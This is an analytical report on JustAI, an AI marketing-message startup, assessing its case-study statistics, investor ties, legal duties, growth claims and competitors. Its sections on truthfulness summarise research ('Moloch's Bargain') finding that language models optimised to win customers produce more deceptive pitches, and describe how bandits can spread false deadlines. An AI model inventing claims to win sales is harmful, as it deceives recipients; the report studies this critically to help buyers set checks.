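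The published percentages would fit twelve tests, of which four won on requests, ten on sessions and eleven on at least one. If none of the new messages in those tests were better than the old ones, chance would still produce four or more request wins between 10% and 48% of the time. Counted by user, only about 20% of the later tests had a winner on requests, which chance could also explain. The ten session wins are far too many to be explained by the number of variants tested, so the new messages probably brought more people to Thumbtack, at least per message sent.

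JustAI attributes revenue gains of $366,000 and $108,000 to two groups of push notifications. It gives no period, margin of error or method for either figure. Since the programme as a whole had no significant effect on requests per user, the gains may partly reflect selecting campaigns that did well by chance.

Thumbtack's own staff have since simulated the effect of a misleading early signal. In the simulation, by Lee and colleagues, software that chose the message with the most signals got only half as many conversions as random choice. Their deployment used an algorithm called LinUCB rather than Thompson sampling, so it didn't test JustAI's method. But their work does show that Thumbtack's problem with clicks wasn't limited to one vendor.

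The planned 1% groups would have been too small for this customer. At 1% of the 3.09 million messages, each group would have received about 31,000. With a 2% request rate, that is enough to detect a lift of about 16% or more, but the two lifts JustAI reported were several times smaller.

### Eight other customers

JustAI has published results for eight more customers in much less detail. Several of the articles still call the product Just Words, so they describe an earlier version of the software.

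| Customer | Metric and lift | Sample | Control | Duration | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notion | Click rate +96% in one campaign | More than 100 variants | Not described | Not given | Number of clicks; how they became revenue |
| ClickUp | Views created +89%, +37% and +19%; tasks created +20%; click rate +26%; view rate +12% | Not given | Unspecified "baselines" | "Within weeks" | Number of users; what the baselines were |
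| Outschool | Membership purchases +33% (first email); purchases +24% (second email) | 307 variants and 4 million messages overall | Not described | A couple of months overall | Group sizes; whether the figures include early losses |
| Grammarly | Email engagement +16%; premium subscriptions +7% | More than 45 variants | Not described | Two months | Number of subscriptions; meaning of "engagement" |
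| BiggerPockets | Email engagement +32%; paid subscriptions +44% | Not given | Not described | Not given | Number of subscriptions; effect of other changes |
| Tumblr | Launch rate +4% to +34% in five tests; open rate +4.7% in a combined test | 83 variants | Yes, size not given | Winners in under two weeks | Number of notifications; any conversion figure |
| Coursera | Enrolment +16.25%; subscriptions +27% and +5.14% | 147 variants and 452,000 messages overall | Not described | A month for the variants, three weeks for revenue | Size of each campaign; results of the others |
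| Lemonade | Clicks per open up by at least 10%; no conversion figure | "Millions of users" | "Small", size not given | Not given | All figures for conversions |

None of the eight published results includes both the number of conversions and the size of the control group, so a reader can't calculate a margin of error for any of them. The lifts may still be accurate. JustAI or its customers may have the counts, and a buyer can ask for them.

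Outschool, which sells online classes for children, comes closest. JustAI's *How Outschool scaled personalization with multi-agent AI decisioning* reports a 24% lift in purchases from the second email and 110 extra conversions in under two weeks. If both figures describe the same comparison, the new emails led to about 570 purchases, compared with about 460 had the same people received the original. If the two groups were the same size, the 95% range for the lift would be about 10% to 40%, which would be a clear success. If the control group was only 10% of customers, it would have made about 51 purchases, and the range would run from a 7% loss to a 65% gain. Chance could then explain the whole lift.

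Outschool changed more than its software. The campaign also tested new topics, layouts and sending days, and Verbose, JustAI's consulting partner, helped with the strategy. An email about *K-Pop Demon Hunters* raised membership purchases by 20%, but a marketer who knew that children loved the film might have had the same idea. JustAI says early results were negative in some customer groups. If the published lifts cover only the later period, they leave out some of the losses from testing. However, clicks and purchases moved in the same direction in every segment, which wasn't true at Thumbtack.

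Tumblr's results show how much a lift can shrink from one test to the next. JustAI first tested five types of push notification separately, with 10 to 22 variants each. The winners raised the launch rate, apparently the share of notifications that led someone to open the app, by 23% to 34% in four tests and by 4% in the fifth. JustAI then put the winners into one combined test, and open rates rose by 4.7%. The metrics may differ, which would account for some of the gap. If they measure much the same thing, the type with the 4% lift would need to account for about 98% of opens to bring the average down to 4.7%. A more likely explanation is the winner's curse, in which variants picked for their high results owe part of those results to chance. JustAI chose 21 winners from 83 variants. The case study's headline calls the 4.7% a boost to "conversions", but the figure is for opens.

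The most striking result is Notion's, where JustAI reports that a 96% lift in one campaign's click rate translated to $1.34 million in annual revenue. JustAI doesn't explain whether Notion measured additional sales or JustAI multiplied the extra clicks by an average value per click. The second method would assume that the additional people who clicked were as likely to buy as those who would have clicked anyway.

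In *Coursera scales personalization with JustAI decisioning*, Mittal reports $160,000 in extra revenue over three weeks. She presents the three lifts in the table as a "sneak peek" at the campaigns, so they are probably among the best. The 452,000 messages average about 3,100 per variant. At a subscription rate of 0.5%, each variant would have led to about 15 subscriptions, too few to tell most variants apart. Comparing all the variants with a control group could still be informative.

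The dollar figures for Notion, Coursera and Thumbtack total about $2 million, a small part of the $100 million in customer revenue that JustAI's lead investor says the company "influenced" in a year.

JustAI measured ClickUp's results by what new users did in the product, such as creating a task, which is more useful than counting opens. But it lists six lifts on several metrics and doesn't say how many metrics it examined. Among enough combinations of metric and user group, some will show large increases by chance.

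The two cases that look oldest offer the thinnest evidence. JustAI reports Grammarly's lifts in a few sentences. JustAI's *AI marketing for BiggerPocket shows 44% gains in premium conversions* describes a community for property investors that, besides changing its wording, automated its campaign setup and began writing to inactive members. Those other changes could have raised subscriptions even with the old wording.

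The insurer Lemonade's results, which JustAI's *Insurance at AI speed* calls "directional", are more useful for their lessons than as evidence of a gain. Subject lines about a low price got more opens but sometimes fewer conversions, while a "friendly reminder" sometimes got fewer opens and more conversions. JustAI also admits that people were tempted to decide too early when p-values were "almost significant".

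### Customers who are also investors

Some of the people who vouch for JustAI have a stake in it or do business with it. In her founder's note on the Series A, Mittal named early supporters at Grammarly, BeReal, Notion and Verbose and wrote that many had joined the round as investors and advisers, but JustAI doesn't specify which ones. Verbose, which worked on the Outschool campaign, also markets its services jointly with JustAI.

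Notion and Figma, two of the users named in Mittal's job advertisement, are also in the portfolio of Base10, the lead investor. Base10 may have heard about JustAI from Notion, or the investors may have introduced the companies to each other. Either would be ordinary in venture capital, but the connection makes a recommendation from Notion or Figma weaker evidence than one from a company without such a link.

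One person can also account for more than one company on the list. JustAI quotes Nirmal Selvaraj on its home page as head of growth engineering at Chime, and the Grammarly case study thanks him as part of the team there. Mittal's note credits a "Nirmal" at Grammarly with trying the unfinished product. He may well have brought JustAI to Chime, which would be a good sign, but a buyer shouldn't count the two endorsements as independent.

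In the nine quotes on the home page, customers praise the product for saving time, testing more messages or sparing engineers work, but none of the quotes includes a measured increase in sales. A buyer could ask for a reference from a customer whose staff have not invested in JustAI, and for the counts from that customer's last three tests, including any that failed.

### What independent experiments have found

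Field experiments by companies with no stake in JustAI suggest what results are realistic. The experiment closest to JustAI's use of AI-written wording comes from Mercari, a Japanese marketplace for second-hand goods. *Using item recommendations and LLMs in marketing email titles* (Jobson, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) describes a week-long test that randomly divided more than a million people who had recently stopped using the app into two equal groups. One group got emails with a fixed title that named the first recommended item. The other got emails with titles written by GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI language model, that described a theme across the recommended items. Mercari chose the items the same way for both groups.

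| Metric | Lift | z-score |
|---|---|---|
| Emails opened | +0.46% | 1.76 |
| Items tapped in the email | +23.63% | 8.11 |
| Buyers who came through the email | +45.12% | 1.29 |
| All buyers | −0.42% | −0.09 |

Only the increase in taps was significant at the 0.05 level, which requires a z-score above about 1.96 or below about -1.96. A difference as large as the 45% one would occur by chance about one time in five, though it would look impressive in a case study. Total purchases didn't measurably change, but the test was too imprecise to rule out anything from a loss of about 10% to a gain of about 9%.

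The group with AI-written titles also received 0.9% fewer emails, a small but highly significant difference. Jobson and colleagues don't explain it, but their software allowed only a few retries when it requested a title, so some emails may never have gone out. Dividing purchases by emails sent would have given the AI-written titles a slight advantage for this reason alone.

Before the test, Mercari's staff reviewed 1,000 sample titles by hand and found unnatural Japanese, sensitive products and awkward combinations of items. They changed the model's instructions and added a word filter, so the result applies to AI-written titles that took considerable human work.

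Evidence on bandits in email is similarly modest. *Beyond Basic A/B testing* (2025) describes a randomised comparison between a company's old email marketing system and a new one with a neural bandit, which uses a neural network to predict the results of each choice. The total value of conversions was 0.94% higher with the new system. The difference was highly significant in a test designed for data in which most people buy nothing and a few spend a lot, but not in a standard t-test, which compares averages (p = 0.249). The new system probably had some effect, but its effect on average value per person remains uncertain.

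Clicks tend to improve more than purchases. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026), a review of AI-written notifications in social media, food delivery and online shopping, found reported increases in click rates of 1% to 14.5%. The largest increases were at companies with the least sophisticated earlier templates. According to the review, companies often changed other parts of their systems at the same time, which makes the effect of the wording hard to isolate.

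Bandits have produced gains of a few percent in other settings. In *Billion-Scale Thumbnail Optimization for Uncurated Short-Form Videos via Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026), Thompson sampling chose the preview images for short videos. Clicks that led to satisfied viewing rose 1.72%, and the number of satisfied users rose 0.68%. *Designing for the Next Click* (2026) tested a bandit that rearranged sections of a shop's product pages. Over nearly two weeks, clicks on the website rose 4.9% and orders rose 2.8%. Choosing images or page layouts differs from choosing emails, but these tests had fixed comparison groups and enough traffic to detect small effects.

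AI writing does better in laboratory-style studies. In the two online experiments of *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), donation appeals by GPT-4.5 outperformed those by people with a background in behavioural science and those by members of the public. Participants read the appeals as part of a study and had only a ten-cent bonus to give away. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) tested AI-written advertisements tailored to personality. People who scored high on openness rated the product 4.14 when the ad matched their personality and 3.71 when it didn't, but for neuroticism the match made no significant difference. Neither study shows how people respond to an email in a crowded inbox.

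JustAI's published lifts in subscriptions, enrolments and purchases range from about 5% to 44%. Most are 16% or more, well above these field results. Gains that large are possible in a single campaign, especially if the old message was poor, but unlikely across a whole marketing programme. Thumbtack's 1.4% and 3.75% are closer to what other companies have found.

A small customer might never confirm gains of that size. To detect a 3% lift in its 8% lesson rate, the language-learning app would need about 200,000 people in each group, which would take 20 months of signups split equally between the groups. Savings in staff time are easier to check. Mittal reports that setting up a campaign at Coursera used to take 20 hours and now takes one or two. The app's team could time its own work before and after a trial.

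## Keeping optimised messages truthful and lawful

A bandit ranks messages by how recipients respond and doesn't check whether they are true. If a false deadline gets more clicks than an honest invitation, the software sends the false deadline to more people. New drafts can then repeat the tactic, because they build on "successful patterns from your past tests", according to JustAI's *Auto-Tune*.

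JustAI's own examples show how untrue claims could get into messages. In one example for its writing tool, JustAI requests three urgent cart reminders. The sample subject lines include "Your cart expires in 2 hours" and "Last chance: Your 15% discount ends tonight". The request includes no expiry time or discount, so the model would have had to invent both unless the account supplied them elsewhere. In another example on the same page, a line about items selling fast is the winning message for new customers with expensive carts. These examples aren't from real campaigns, but a marketer in a hurry might well copy them.

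### A misleading subject line that wins on clicks

Suppose the language-learning app tries two email subject lines, sending each to 10,000 people. The first, "Your first lesson takes five minutes", is true, but the second, "Your free account expires tonight", is false because free accounts never expire.

| | "Five minutes" | "Expires tonight" |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 400 | 600 |
| Paid subscriptions | 60 | 72 |
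| Cancelled and refunded within two months | 9 | 30 |
| Subscriptions kept | 51 | 42 |
| Unsubscribes from email | 30 | 150 |

The false line gets 50% more clicks and 20% more sales, so a bandit would favour it on either metric. Suppose a kept subscription is worth $60 and each unsubscribe costs the app $2 in future sales. The honest line earns 51 × $60 − 30 × $2 = $3,000. The false one earns 42 × $60 − 150 × $2 = $2,220, or 26% less.

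Cancellations come too late to guide the software, and the difference between 51 and 42 kept subscriptions could easily be chance. Unsubscribes are a better warning sign. After 1,000 sends, the honest line should have about three and the false one about fifteen. If the team paused any variant with ten or more unsubscribes in its first 1,000 sends, it would catch the false line about 93% of the time and mistakenly pause the honest one about once in 900 tests.

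The team could also subtract unsubscribes in the campaign's weighted score. If clicks have a weight of 1, unsubscribes need a weight above (6% − 4%) ÷ (1.5% − 0.3%), or about 1.7, for the honest line to score higher. Even then, the penalty works only on falsehoods that lead people to unsubscribe, so an exaggeration that nobody notices would still score higher than the honest line.

JustAI's *Lifecycle Messaging Field Guide*, which draws on 793 experiments at more than 30 brands, advises against relying on countdowns to pressure customers. Bare warnings about expiring streaks or long absences got 10% to 16% fewer opens, across 5.9 million sends. But the guide also advises against judging messages by opens, because some win-back emails raised course enrolment by 15% to 20% while their open rates fell. The case against countdowns therefore rests on a metric that JustAI itself distrusts. Reminding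 learners how far they had already come, another kind of pressure, raised enrolment by 18.1%, and such a reminder can be entirely truthful. The guide gives no unsubscribe or cancellation figures for any of these campaigns.

### What "Moloch's Bargain" measured

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training a language model to win customers makes it less truthful. Their title is a name for competitive success at the cost of safe and honest behaviour. The sales experiment had four steps:

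1. A model read an Amazon description of an electronics product and wrote sales pitches. Its instructions told it to stay true to the description.
2. GPT-4o mini played 20 customers with different biographies. Each compared two pitches, commented on them and chose one to buy.
3. Training taught the model to imitate the pitch that most customers preferred. This is called rejection fine-tuning. A second method, text feedback, also taught the model to predict the customers' comments.
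4. The trained model competed with its untrained version on 1,024 new products, and GPT-4o flagged pitches that looked deceptive.

El and Zou used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Model and training | Comparisons won against the untrained model | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
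| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

The abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. Rejection fine-tuning produced the sales increase, with a rise of only 5.7% in the rate of messages flagged as deceptive, while text feedback produced the 14.0% rise. The sales increase is a gain in share, measured in percentage points above an even split, because every simulated customer had to buy one of the two products.

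The 14.0% rise amounts to about three more flagged pitches per thousand. GPT-4o judged the pitches three times, and in two runs the trained and untrained Llama had the same rate, 2.54%. The whole difference came from the third run. Qwen's increase under rejection fine-tuning was more consistent, but that model won hardly any more customers. With 1,024 products, chance could easily explain any one of the four increases.

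The overall pattern is more persuasive. El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers described only by age, income and similar facts, and flagged rates rose in all eight sales comparisons, though these shared four baselines and so are not independent. The individual failures are also recognisable. One trained model advertised "soft and flexible silicone" for a watch case whose description named no material. In a separate test on social media, the share of posts with invented figures rose from 1.66% to 4.79% for Qwen under text feedback but fell from 7.78% to 5.53% for Llama.

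Human participants also preferred the trained Llama's pitches. In a survey on 49 products, 38 people chose them in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. The reported p-value overstates the certainty because it treats all 925 choices as independent, although each person made about 24 of them. Participants did not buy anything and could not discover that a claim was false. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise invented facts.

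### How closely the experiment resembles JustAI

The largest difference is that El and Zou changed the models themselves, while JustAI's documented Auto-Tune loop changes the prompt. JustAI's *Trust Center* lists OpenAI and Anthropic as suppliers of the models that write its messages. JustAI's customers also approve drafts, but nobody reviewed the pitches in the experiment.

Selection alone can still spread a false claim. Suppose 2 of 100 drafts contain a false claim and both finish in the top ten because of their bigger promises. Drafts with false claims then make up 20% of the winners, and the next prompt is for more messages like the winners.

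*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested the effect of prompting without any such training. Chat assistants instructed to persuade used superlatives and emotional language for sponsored books far more often than for other books, a gap of 96 percentage points. Outright fabrication rose by only 3 points. Without the instruction, the assistants described both kinds of book alike. These results suggest that a buyer of marketing software should expect slanted emphasis much more often than invented facts. A fact-check will catch invented facts but may miss the slant.

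Simulated customers may also be too easy to fool. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), AI agents bought services from AI experts who knew more than the buyers did. Over repeated rounds, the experts got away with widespread fraud, apparently because the buyers looked mostly at prices. Real recipients can cancel, complain or unsubscribe, but this protects them only if the software takes those reactions into account.

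Some companies train their writing models on live results. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an ad-writing model that learned from how ads performed. A ten-week trial with 34,849 American advertisers measured the model's effect on their results, but not whether the ads were truthful. A buyer should ask whether JustAI trains any model this way or plans to. If so, El and Zou's findings would apply more directly.

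### Checks a buyer can set

| Check | A rule for the language-learning app | What JustAI documents |
|---|---|---|
| Approved facts and offers | Every claim matches a dated list of prices, features and discounts | Room for instructions in the prompt; no automatic comparison with a list |
| Banned claims | No false deadlines, invented scarcity or promises of fluency | Compliance rules in the prompt; no separate block on finished drafts |
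| Unsubscribes and complaints | Pause a variant at ten unsubscribes in 1,000 sends | Unsubscribe rate on the dashboard; no automatic stop |
| Contact frequency | At most three marketing messages a week from all campaigns | No cap |
| Translation | A native speaker approves each language | Strongly recommended, but left to the customer |
| Audit record | Full wording, approver, dates and recipients | A record of each call with the variant's ID; no approver listed |

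Rules in a prompt are weaker than a check on the finished text. El and Zou's models had clear instructions to stay truthful and still produced deceptive pitches. JustAI puts its compliance rules in the prompt, so the main documented safeguard after the text is generated is the customer's approval, which is weaker when customers approve drafts in bulk. The sending platform may not help. *Add guardrails to the content AI creates* (2026) describes filters for Customer.io's own AI tools that cover harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content. These filters are off by default, and none is designed to catch a false discount.

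Approved facts need end dates. If somebody approves "Your discount ends tonight" on Monday, when it is true, the bandit may still be sending it on Wednesday, after the discount has ended, because it outperformed the other variants. The app's team could fill in the deadline from its database of current offers and archive the variant when the offer ends.

Iterable lets customers include unsubscribes in the events it sends to JustAI, and the team should select them during setup so that people can act on the data. Spam complaints need separate attention because JustAI does not list them among its standard metrics. Google tells bulk senders to keep complaints from Gmail users below 0.3%. A sender that exceeds the limit risks having even its honest emails land in spam.

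A frequency cap belongs where the customer can count every message, because each campaign may look reasonable alone while one person receives five messages in a day. Sailthru (2025), another sending platform, announced an account-wide email cap by day, week or month. If the app sent some messages through JustAI's own delivery and others through Braze, a cap in one system would not count messages sent through the other.

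Native speakers can check meaning as well as grammar, since a translation can turn "may help" into "will help". This check may also improve campaign results. In its field guide, JustAI reports that the same language tended to do worst across many campaigns, which it usually attributes to poor translation.

### Duties in the United States

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, on which El and Zou based their test, outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. The agency does not have to show that anyone intended to deceive, so a company cannot defend a deceptive message by saying that software chose it.

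The CAN-SPAM Act adds rules for commercial email. It does not require consent in advance, but the sender must:

- use accurate sender details and a subject line that doesn't mislead people about the contents;
- identify the message as an advertisement and include a postal address;
- offer a working way to opt out and honour requests within ten business days.

Penalties can exceed $50,000 per email. A welcome message that only helps someone use a new account may be exempt from most of these rules as a "transactional or relationship" message, but one whose main purpose is to sell the paid plan must follow all of them.

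State law can be stricter. In *Brown v. Old Navy* (2025), Washington's supreme court held that the state's email law covers any false or misleading information in a subject line. The plaintiffs alleged that sales continued after their advertised deadlines. At the time, the law provided damages of $500 per email, so a false "ends tonight" sent to 500 Washington residents could have cost the sender $250,000.

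### Duties in the European Union

The ePrivacy Directive generally requires consent before a company sends marketing email to an individual. As an exception, a company may email existing customers about its own similar products without consent, provided they could opt out when they gave their address and can opt out in every message. In *Inteligo Media* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that signing up for a free account can count as a sale under this exception. This helps the language-learning app, though it should still check how each country applies the exception. The EU's data protection authorities also apply the directive's cookie rule to the invisible images that record email opens, so tracking opens usually needs consent.

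Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can object at any time to the use of their data for direct marketing, including related profiling, and the company must then stop. If someone accepts the newsletter but objects to profiling, the app could send them the original message without passing any attributes to JustAI. The GDPR sets stricter limits on automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. These limits would rarely apply to choosing a subject line but might apply to deciding who gets a loan offer.

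JustAI's *Privacy Policy* classes pseudonymous user IDs as data that is not personally identifiable. The company running the app can link those IDs to its users, so it must still treat them as personal data under the GDPR. The policy's main section, last updated in June 2025, also states that JustAI doesn't require personal information such as email addresses, but JustAI's own email delivery service needs them. A customer using that service should request a data processing agreement that covers it.

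EU consumer law also bans trying to push people into an immediate decision by falsely claiming that an offer will be available only for a very limited time. This would cover many false countdowns, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

The transparency duties in the EU AI Act were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Providers of systems that generate text must mark the output as artificial in a way software can detect, with exceptions such as standard editing help. EU lawmakers have worked on a later date for systems already on the market, so a buyer should ask JustAI and its model suppliers which date applies to them. The Act does not generally require a visible "written by AI" label on a marketing email, because its labelling rule for text covers material published to inform the public on matters of public interest. A chatbot linked from the email would normally have to identify itself as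 AI.

### Who answers for a false message

In both the United States and the EU, the company whose product a message advertises is primarily responsible for keeping that message truthful and lawful. It cannot transfer this responsibility to a supplier by contract, but it can negotiate compensation for losses the supplier causes.

JustAI may also be liable. The FTC warns in its CAN-SPAM guidance that both the company promoted in an email and the company that sends it can be responsible. The law exempts businesses that only relay messages automatically to addresses someone else has chosen. JustAI has a weaker claim to that exemption when it also writes and selects the wording. The exemption matters more now that JustAI has launched a delivery service.

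The FTC can also pursue a business that gives others the means to deceive. In 2024 it used this theory against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, but in December 2025 it set aside the resulting order. So customers can't count on regulators to hold a software supplier responsible.

The GDPR places the main responsibility for personal data on the "controller", the company that decides why and how to use it. The app would normally be the controller and JustAI its "processor". A processor is liable if it breaks its own GDPR duties or ignores the controller's lawful instructions. If JustAI used one customer's data for its own purposes, it could become a controller for that use.

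The contract should state who checks claims, who can stop a campaign and how quickly JustAI must withdraw a false variant. JustAI promises a response to urgent issues within four hours, but its support hours are 9am to 6pm Pacific time on weekdays. A false discount that goes out on a Friday night could run all weekend unless the customer can stop it without JustAI's help.

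## Judging the company's growth figures and competitors

A customer that relies on JustAI's contract terms also needs JustAI to stay in business. The company and its lead investor have given several growth figures since June 2026, but not the details an outsider would need to check them.

### Fivefold growth from an unknown base

JustAI announced that its ARR had grown "5X" during "this year". The announcement came out in June, so the growth could cover less than six months or the previous twelve. Since JustAI gave no starting figure, the claim fits companies of very different sizes:

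| | Starting ARR of $200,000 | Starting ARR of $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| ARR after fivefold growth | $1 million | $10 million |
| ARR added | $800,000 | $8 million |
| New contracts needed at $50,000 a year each | 16 | 160 |
| Average per customer, with 22 customers | $45,000 | $455,000 |
| Price as a multiple of ARR, if the company was worth $170 million | 170 times | 17 times |

The 22 customers are the companies named in logos and testimonials on JustAI's home page. The company may have others, and some of the 22 may have left. Still, $455,000 a year is a lot to pay for choosing the wording of messages, so the smaller starting figure seems more likely.

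JustAI's job advertisement, *Founding Account Executive*, supports the same conclusion. The company was looking for its "first dedicated sales hire" to work directly with Mittal, and listed a team of five. The advertisement is undated, but it probably predates the Series A because it names Y Combinator and Peak XV as backers but not Base10. Founders who do all the selling would struggle to sign 160 contracts in a year, though they could reach $10 million with a few very large ones.

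Accounting rules don't define ARR, so the definition a company uses also matters. If a customer pays $10,000 a month for a three-month pilot, a startup could report $120,000 of ARR even though the customer has committed to only $30,000. An investor can avoid this problem by asking for a figure that counts only signed annual contracts.

### What "$100 million influenced" could mean

The largest number in the announcement comes from Rexhi Dollaku, a general partner at Base10, who credited JustAI with "over $100 million in customer revenue influenced last year". A day later, VCCircle's *JustAI, Bodycraft, Ikin Global pocket early-stage cheques* (2026) reported JustAI's claim that it had "helped generate" this revenue. That wording suggests a larger role for the software, but neither the announcement nor the article explains how the figure was calculated.

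In marketing, influenced revenue often means everything spent by people who received a message, including those who would have bought anyway. If JustAI counts this way, the revenue its software caused depends on the lift:

extra revenue = influenced revenue × lift ÷ (1 + lift)

A 3% lift would mean that $2.9 million of the $100 million was extra revenue, and a 10% lift would mean $9.1 million was. Several suppliers can also claim the same sale. If someone sees an advertisement, gets an email that JustAI wrote and Braze sent, and then buys a $60 subscription, the advertising platform, Braze and JustAI could each count the $60.

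JustAI has publicly reported about $1.8 million in extra revenue for Thumbtack and Notion combined, less than 2% of the $100 million total. Its other customers could have gained much more. Coursera's reported $160,000 in three weeks would come to about $2.8 million over a year at the same rate. But for the software to have caused the whole $100 million, the 22 named companies would have needed to gain an average of $4.5 million, more than JustAI has reported for any customer.

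The software's price is another reason to doubt the $100 million figure. If JustAI's ARR was between $1 million and $10 million and it produced $100 million in extra sales, customers were getting $10 to $100 in extra sales for each dollar they paid, and JustAI could have charged far more. The figure is more likely a broad count of influenced revenue.

### Six hundred decisions a month or millions a day

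VCCircle also reported that JustAI supports "more than 600 AI-driven marketing decisions per month". JustAI's feature announcement refers to "millions of daily content decisions". Even one million a day would be 30 million a month, or 50,000 times VCCircle's figure.

Both figures for decisions could be true if they count different things. The larger number appears in a passage about choosing a variant for each message. The smaller one could count decisions about whole campaigns, such as launching a test or retiring a variant. With 22 customers, 600 a month would be about 27 per customer, which is reasonable. Or somebody may have dropped the word "million". That would make it 600 million a month, or 20 million a day, which would fit the other claim. JustAI could settle this by saying what it counts as a decision.

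The larger figure, two million decisions a day, also implies very fast growth. JustAI said it sent more than 10 million emails in 2024, or roughly 27,000 a day, so two million would be over 70 times as many. One customer that sends many push notifications could account for the difference, but the same announcement also calls the system "scalable to millions of daily decisions", which describes capacity rather than use.

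Auxia, a competitor, claims to make 400 million decisions a day, according to TechIntelPro's *Auxia Surpasses 100 Billion Autonomous Decisions as Agentic AI Reshapes Enterprise Marketing* (2026). Decision counts measure traffic, so the figure doesn't show that Auxia's software is better or even more widely used than JustAI's. Software that chooses badly can make as many decisions as software that chooses well, and one user can generate many of them. If an app's home screen has five slots and software fills each one separately, a person who opens the app ten times a day generates 50 decisions, while an email with a new subject line might count as one.

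### The market figures

In its announcement, JustAI cites Gartner's 2026 survey of marketing chiefs, which found that they allocate 15.3% of their budgets to AI and that only 30% feel ready to scale it. In Gartner's 2025 survey, marketing budgets averaged 7.7% of company revenue. At those rates, a company with $100 million in revenue would spend about $1.2 million a year on AI in marketing. JustAI would have to compete for that money with tools for advertising, images, research and customer service.

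JustAI presents the 30% as a sign of demand, since companies that aren't ready may want help. But those companies may also take longer to buy, or lack the data and staff to use the product well. An investor can't tell from the survey which effect is larger.

The company also cites a count of more than 15,000 marketing technology products, which comes from the 2025 edition of an annual list by the analysts Scott Brinker and Frans Riemersma. The list had 15,384 entries, ranging from advertising software to webinar tools, so most don't compete with JustAI. The count supports the complaint that marketers have too many tools to choose from, but a startup selling another tool has to persuade them to drop something else.

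EMARKETER's *Marketing's AI agents are only as good as the data* (2026) describes AI tools for writing and running campaigns as increasingly interchangeable and attributes competitive advantage to the quality of customer data. The article draws on an interview with an executive at Rokt mParticle, which sells customer data software and so benefits from this view. The argument still applies to JustAI, which gets its language models from OpenAI and Anthropic and uses a common kind of bandit algorithm. JustAI could have an advantage over newcomers in its experience from hundreds of past experiments, but that advantage would be small if its contracts don't allow it to use one customer's results to improve another's campaigns. An investor should ask whether they do.

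### How the competitors differ

| Company | What its software decides | Does it send messages? | How it learns | Recent price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustAI | Wording for each person; order of emails in a series | Yes, or through another platform | Thompson sampling on responses | About $17 million raised in 2026; valuation undisclosed |
| Braze | Message, offer, channel, timing and frequency, through OfferFit's technology | Yes | Reinforcement learning on results the customer chooses | Paid $325 million for OfferFit in 2025 |
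| Hightouch | Message, channel and timing | Mainly through other platforms | Reinforcement learning on data from the customer's own warehouse | Raised $80 million at $1.2 billion in 2025 |
| Auxia | Content and timing | Mainly through the customer's existing channels | Models that use the customer's first-party data | – |
| Gradial | How to carry out content work across marketing tools | No | Does not rank messages by recipients' responses | Raised $65 million at $675 million in 2026 |

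Braze is the most important competitor because many potential customers already pay for it. Braze agreed to buy OfferFit, a startup that used reinforcement learning to personalise marketing, in March 2025 and completed the purchase that June. In its blog article on decisioning, JustAI describes Braze as a platform where "AI assists rather than decides" and a person still writes the copy and builds the sequence. The article mentions Braze's predictive features but leaves out OfferFit, which makes the kind of automatic choice that JustAI claims as its own advantage. OfferFit is therefore a better comparison for buyers to use than Braze's older tools.

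Hightouch began by moving data from a company's warehouse, its central database, into marketing software. This helps customers who already keep clean purchase records there, because Hightouch's optimiser can learn from them directly. A company without a good warehouse would have to build one first, and might find JustAI quicker to set up.

Gradial overlaps with JustAI much less than its marketing suggests. Its agents do production work, such as updating web pages and assembling campaigns in the tools a large company already owns. Dina says Insight Partners led Gradial's Series C and quotes Gradial's ambition to be the "AI glue" between such tools. A company could use Gradial to build an email and JustAI to choose its subject line. Gradial's valuation shows that investors will pay a lot for marketing agents, but OfferFit's $325 million price is a better guide to the value of JustAI's kind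 of product, although it included a team and customers that JustAI doesn't have.

Companies are still entering the category. On 2 December 2026 Netcore, an Indian company that calls itself "the agentic marketing platform", announced a decisioning engine and pricing "geared towards driving business outcomes", according to a press release in Business Standard, *Netcore launches Zeno* (2026). How well such pricing protects the customer depends on how the contract defines an outcome. Suppose a supplier charges $5 for each subscription from someone who received its messages. If 10,000 people subscribe and the true lift is 3%, the messages caused only about 290 of those subscriptions. The customer pays $50,000, or about $172 for each extra subscription. A fee based on the difference from a control group would avoid charging for subscriptions that would have happened anyway.

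Testing suppliers directly against each other would be fairest, but few customers have enough users to do it. The language-learning app could randomly assign new users to JustAI, a competitor or the original email. At an 8% lesson rate, each group would need about 20,000 users to detect a 10% relative difference between any two, and signing them up would take three months. If the suppliers differed by only 2%, the test would take about six years. Most buyers can't measure which algorithm is better, so they will have to choose on price, setup work, reporting and control over approvals.

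### Competing with its own partners

JustAI's clearest change of direction since the funding round is its move into message delivery. In its article on decisioning, the company promised to work with a customer's sending software "rather than replacing it". By the Series A, Mittal was writing that JustAI had started with optimisation on the "pre-AI stack", which she didn't expect to survive, and was now "tearing apart the entire marketing stack". Entrepreneur India reported a milder plan to spend the following 12 months helping large companies combine scattered tools into one layer for knowledge and decisions. The full-stack launch is closer to what Mittal described than to that plan.

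JustAI has good reasons to move into delivering messages itself. When it works through Braze, it depends on Braze's features for requesting wording and returning results, and Braze controls their price and terms. With its own delivery, JustAI gets results sooner and can change the timing and order of messages without going through another system. It can also charge for sending, and a customer whose contacts and campaigns are all in JustAI will find it harder to leave, which is better for the investor than for the customer.

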